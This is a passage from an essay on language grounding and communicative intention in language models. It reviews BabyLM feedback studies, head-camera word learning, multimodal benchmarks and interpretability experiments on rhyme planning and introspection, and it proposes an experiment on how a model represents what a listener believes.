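Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry that learned from a teacher beat the entries in the main text-only track. For the 2026 challenge, they dropped the separate track for learning from a teacher, partly because it had attracted few entries, and let anyone use a teacher.

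A teacher model's opinion of a story isn't much like what a toddler hears from her mother. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, got closer by using transcripts of real families. They trained programs to predict, from what a child had said, how a caregiver would respond, and used the predictions to reward small networks that had read 100,000, one million or ten million words addressed to children. They compared four kinds of response:

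- reusing the child's sentence pattern, as when "I eat" gets the answer "Mommy eats too"
- showing whether the child has been understood, with "okay" or "what?"
- staying on the child's topic
- responding warmly

The first kind helped most, raising the chance that a sentence from the model was grammatical by 7.7 percentage points after a million words of reading and 6.0 points after ten million. Learning to avoid "what?" raised it by 5.0 and 3.1 points after the same amounts of reading. Rewarding the model when the caregiver stayed on topic lowered it by 9.2 and 6.1 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because caregivers often respond to a mistake by repeating what the child meant in the correct form, so mistakes earn a reward too.

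All of these effects were smaller after ten million words than after one million. We would expect this if feedback only helped the models learn sooner what more text would also teach them, but two amounts of text are too few to establish a trend. None of the caregivers' responses reliably helped the models prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. An artificial reward for grammar did help, so the tests could detect an improvement.

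A model can also learn from conversation without taking part in one. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on dialogue between children and caregivers, ten million words in total. It preferred a child's real reply to a random one 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a standard model. Further training on 18,000 such pairs raised the dialogue model's score to 68.4%. It did worse on a standard grammar test, scoring 56% against the standard model's 72%. Choosing a fitting reply is closer than grammar to what a speaker needs, but here too the standard model could do it, though less well.

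Beuls and Van Eecke could fairly object that the models in these experiments never observed the events their words described, such as a bear disappearing. Even when Xu and colleagues' two models talked about toys, neither could see any.

### Words from a child's camera

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on what one child saw as well as what he heard. The child wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking hours, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The model turns frames and utterances into vectors. Training moves the vectors of a frame and an utterance together if they occurred at the same moment, and apart if they didn't.

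Vong and colleagues tested their model on 22 words, such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs", each time giving it one word and four pictures from the child's world. It picked the right picture 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A well-known model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web scored 66.7%. Vong and colleagues' model fell to 34.7% on photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, which looked quite unlike the child's home.

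The best part of the study is a control that varies only the learning history. Vong and colleagues trained a second model on the same frames and utterances, but shuffled them so that the words no longer matched what the child was seeing. It scored 26.7%, no better than guessing. This is close to Bender and Koller's case of unconnected text and photographs, and the result is what they predicted. However, the model learns about words only from the frames paired with them, not from the surrounding words, so it couldn't match a map of words with a map of pictures, as Søgaard proposes. A learner that could use both sources might do better with shuffled data.

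The first model learned to match words with pictures without ever speaking, pointing or getting an answer from anyone. Its data did contain traces of joint attention, because the camera pointed roughly where the child was facing, and his parents often talked about what he was looking at. But the model was more like an onlooker than a participant. If knowing which things a word applies to requires having taken part in joint attention, it is hard to explain how the model learned to pick out cribs. Someone could reply that matching words with pictures isn't yet knowing what a word applies to, which is roughly what Coelho Mollo and Millière would say.

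One child's videos might have been unusually helpful, so Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, trained separate models on three children's recordings, more than 500 hours in all, transcribed automatically. The models scored 51%, 49% and 43% when tested on 41 kinds of object with pictures from each child's own surroundings. More data helped surprisingly little, as a model trained on about three and a half times the data from the original child scored 63.2% on the original 22 words.

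The parents of the child whose model did worst often talked about things that were out of view. Vong and Lake counted the moments at which words and picture matched well, and found 9,320 for the most successful model, 3,514 for the next and 3,223 for the last. They conclude that the number of such moments is what matters. The models' ranking fits that conclusion, but the gaps between their scores aren't proportional to the gaps between the counts. The first child had nearly three times as many good moments as the second, and his model scored only two points higher, while the second and third children's models differed by six points with almost the same number of good moments.

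These models also go over the same data many times, which no child can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports one critic's view that this invalidates any conclusion about human minds, and trains a model on a single pass through a child's recordings in chronological order. The model still learned to connect words with what they are about.

### Do pictures improve a model's grasp of words?

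A model trained only on text can't take a test with pictures, so researchers use text-only tests to compare it with models trained on pictures as well. In the 2025 BabyLM challenge, the organisers' two models trained on pictures and captions scored 54.7 and 55.8 on the text-only tests, and GPT-2 Small, trained only on text, scored 55.4. The only outside entry in the picture track scored 49.0. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* also found that models trained with pictures score lower than text-only models on tests that involve only language.

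The tests largely measure grammar, inference and general knowledge, so this result doesn't show that seeing things contributes nothing to meaning. Charpentier and colleagues also suspect that the ready-made picture data they supplied held the entrants back. A small result from Vong and Lake is more directly about word meaning. When they trained the model to predict the next word as well as match words with frames, its word similarities came closer to people's judgements. So text contributed something to this aspect of meaning that the pictures had not.

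A learner given both words and perception may also fail to connect them if nothing in its training depends on the connection. Xie and Alanwar trained a program to control a robot using a camera image and an instruction. In some scenes only the instruction showed which task to do, and the program followed it 98% of the time. In others the layout of the objects had always been enough to identify the task. When Xie and Alanwar changed the instruction in those scenes, the program never followed the new one. A different type of program did so in 28% of the same trials, so the outcome also depends on the design and the rest of the training. The first program had often received words alongside images, but in those scenes it had never needed the words. As with the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin, what a learner has to use a symbol for may matter more than whether it has encountered the symbol and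 the thing together.

### Looking for intentions inside a model

None of these experiments measures a communicative intention. Another approach is to ignore learning history and look inside the model for a state that functions as an intention.

Researchers at Anthropic did something like this with rhymes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activity that represented "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When they suppressed this activity, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green", though it no longer rhymed. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting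 activity for a word made the line end in that word about 70% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model selected a later word early and then picked the words leading up to it. It also suggests that a system that produces one token at a time can plan beyond the next one. However, the method found such plans in only about half of the poems the researchers examined, and the model may have written the rest without planning ahead.

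Later that year Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone else has written into its answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey showed a model a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in "bread" as the model's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but inserted activity representing bread into the model's processing of the text before the answer. This time the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. Inserting activity for an unrelated word didn't have this effect.

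The text was the same both times, so the model can't have decided only by judging whether "bread" suited a crooked painting. Its answer depended on whether its earlier activity had leaned towards that word. At least sometimes, then, a model can check the transcript against its earlier activity. This is some reason to doubt that a chatbot would defend any answer somebody had secretly written into its side of the conversation. The inserted activity may only have made bread seem relevant, and the model may have accepted the word for that reason. But a person who says a word because it was already on her mind, and later recognises it as hers for the same reason, has come close to meaning to say it.

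The ability is unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey inserted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, though it hardly ever reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. Models with only pretraining did much worse, because they reported inserted thoughts that weren't there. So an ability that has some connection with meaning what one says varied with the models' history. But the helpful part of that history was post-training at a company, which is not much like a childhood, and a larger model might manage without it.

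Planning to say "rabbit" is still not the same as intending to affect an audience. A man making up a couplet in the bath plans his rhymes without trying to tell anybody anything. When he tells his daughter that the bath is too hot for her, he plans his words so that she will believe it. If he saw that she already believed it, he wouldn't need to speak, and if she misheard him, he would choose other words. The experiment shows that the rhyming model planned a word, but not that the plan served any aim involving a reader.

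### Changing only what the listener believes

An experiment could look for that further aim. In the case of the woman in Queens who asks a chatbot how to get to New York University, researchers would first have to find the activity in the model that represents what she believes. They could compare many conversations in which the user has shown that she thinks the F train is running with many in which she has shown that she thinks it isn't, and look for activity that differs consistently between them. Kwon's finding that models register what their users want makes it likely that such activity exists, though it might be hard to separate from the model's other activity.

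The researchers would then take one conversation and change only that activity, not the words, so that the model represents her as believing that the F isn't running. The model's own information about the trains has to stay the same, which they could check by asking it separately whether the F is running. If the chatbot is trying to get her to believe that the F will take her there, it should now add that the train is running after all. If they make the model represent her as already knowing that the train is running, the chatbot should leave that out.

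Almost any interference with a network changes what it writes, so a different answer would be weak evidence by itself. As controls, the researchers would need to make random changes of the same size, and to change what the model represents someone else as believing, such as the woman's brother. Neither should produce the remark about the F. They would also need to test many different beliefs for the woman. If the model represents her as distrusting chatbots, it might refer her to the official map, and if it represents her as confusing the F with the 7, it might describe the colour of the sign. If the replies varied with her supposed beliefs, always in the way that would lead her to the same conclusion, they would be hard to explain without an aim that concerns her.

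To test Grice's second clause, the experiment would have to change the model's representation of what she thinks the message is. For example, she might mistake the directions for a pop-up advertisement and still take the F. A system whose only goal was to get her on the right train would then have no reason to correct her, but a speaker who wanted her to recognise that it was *telling* her something would make clear that the directions were the answer to her question.

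The experiment could help show whether a system that plans its words also intends to affect an audience, but it couldn't settle whether any such intention belonged to the network or only to the assistant the network was playing.

Researchers could also test whether history matters by running the experiment on copies of one network that had been trained differently. One copy would have been trained only to predict text. Another would have been rewarded for answers that a program can check. A third would have talked to partners who had to act on what it told them, and who went to the wrong place when it was unclear. If only the third copy adjusted its replies to its listener's beliefs, and this remained true for larger networks, that would be the best evidence so far that a speaker of this kind needs a history of being understood. If the copy trained only on predicting text also did this, a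 network could learn to adjust its words to a listener without ever having had one.
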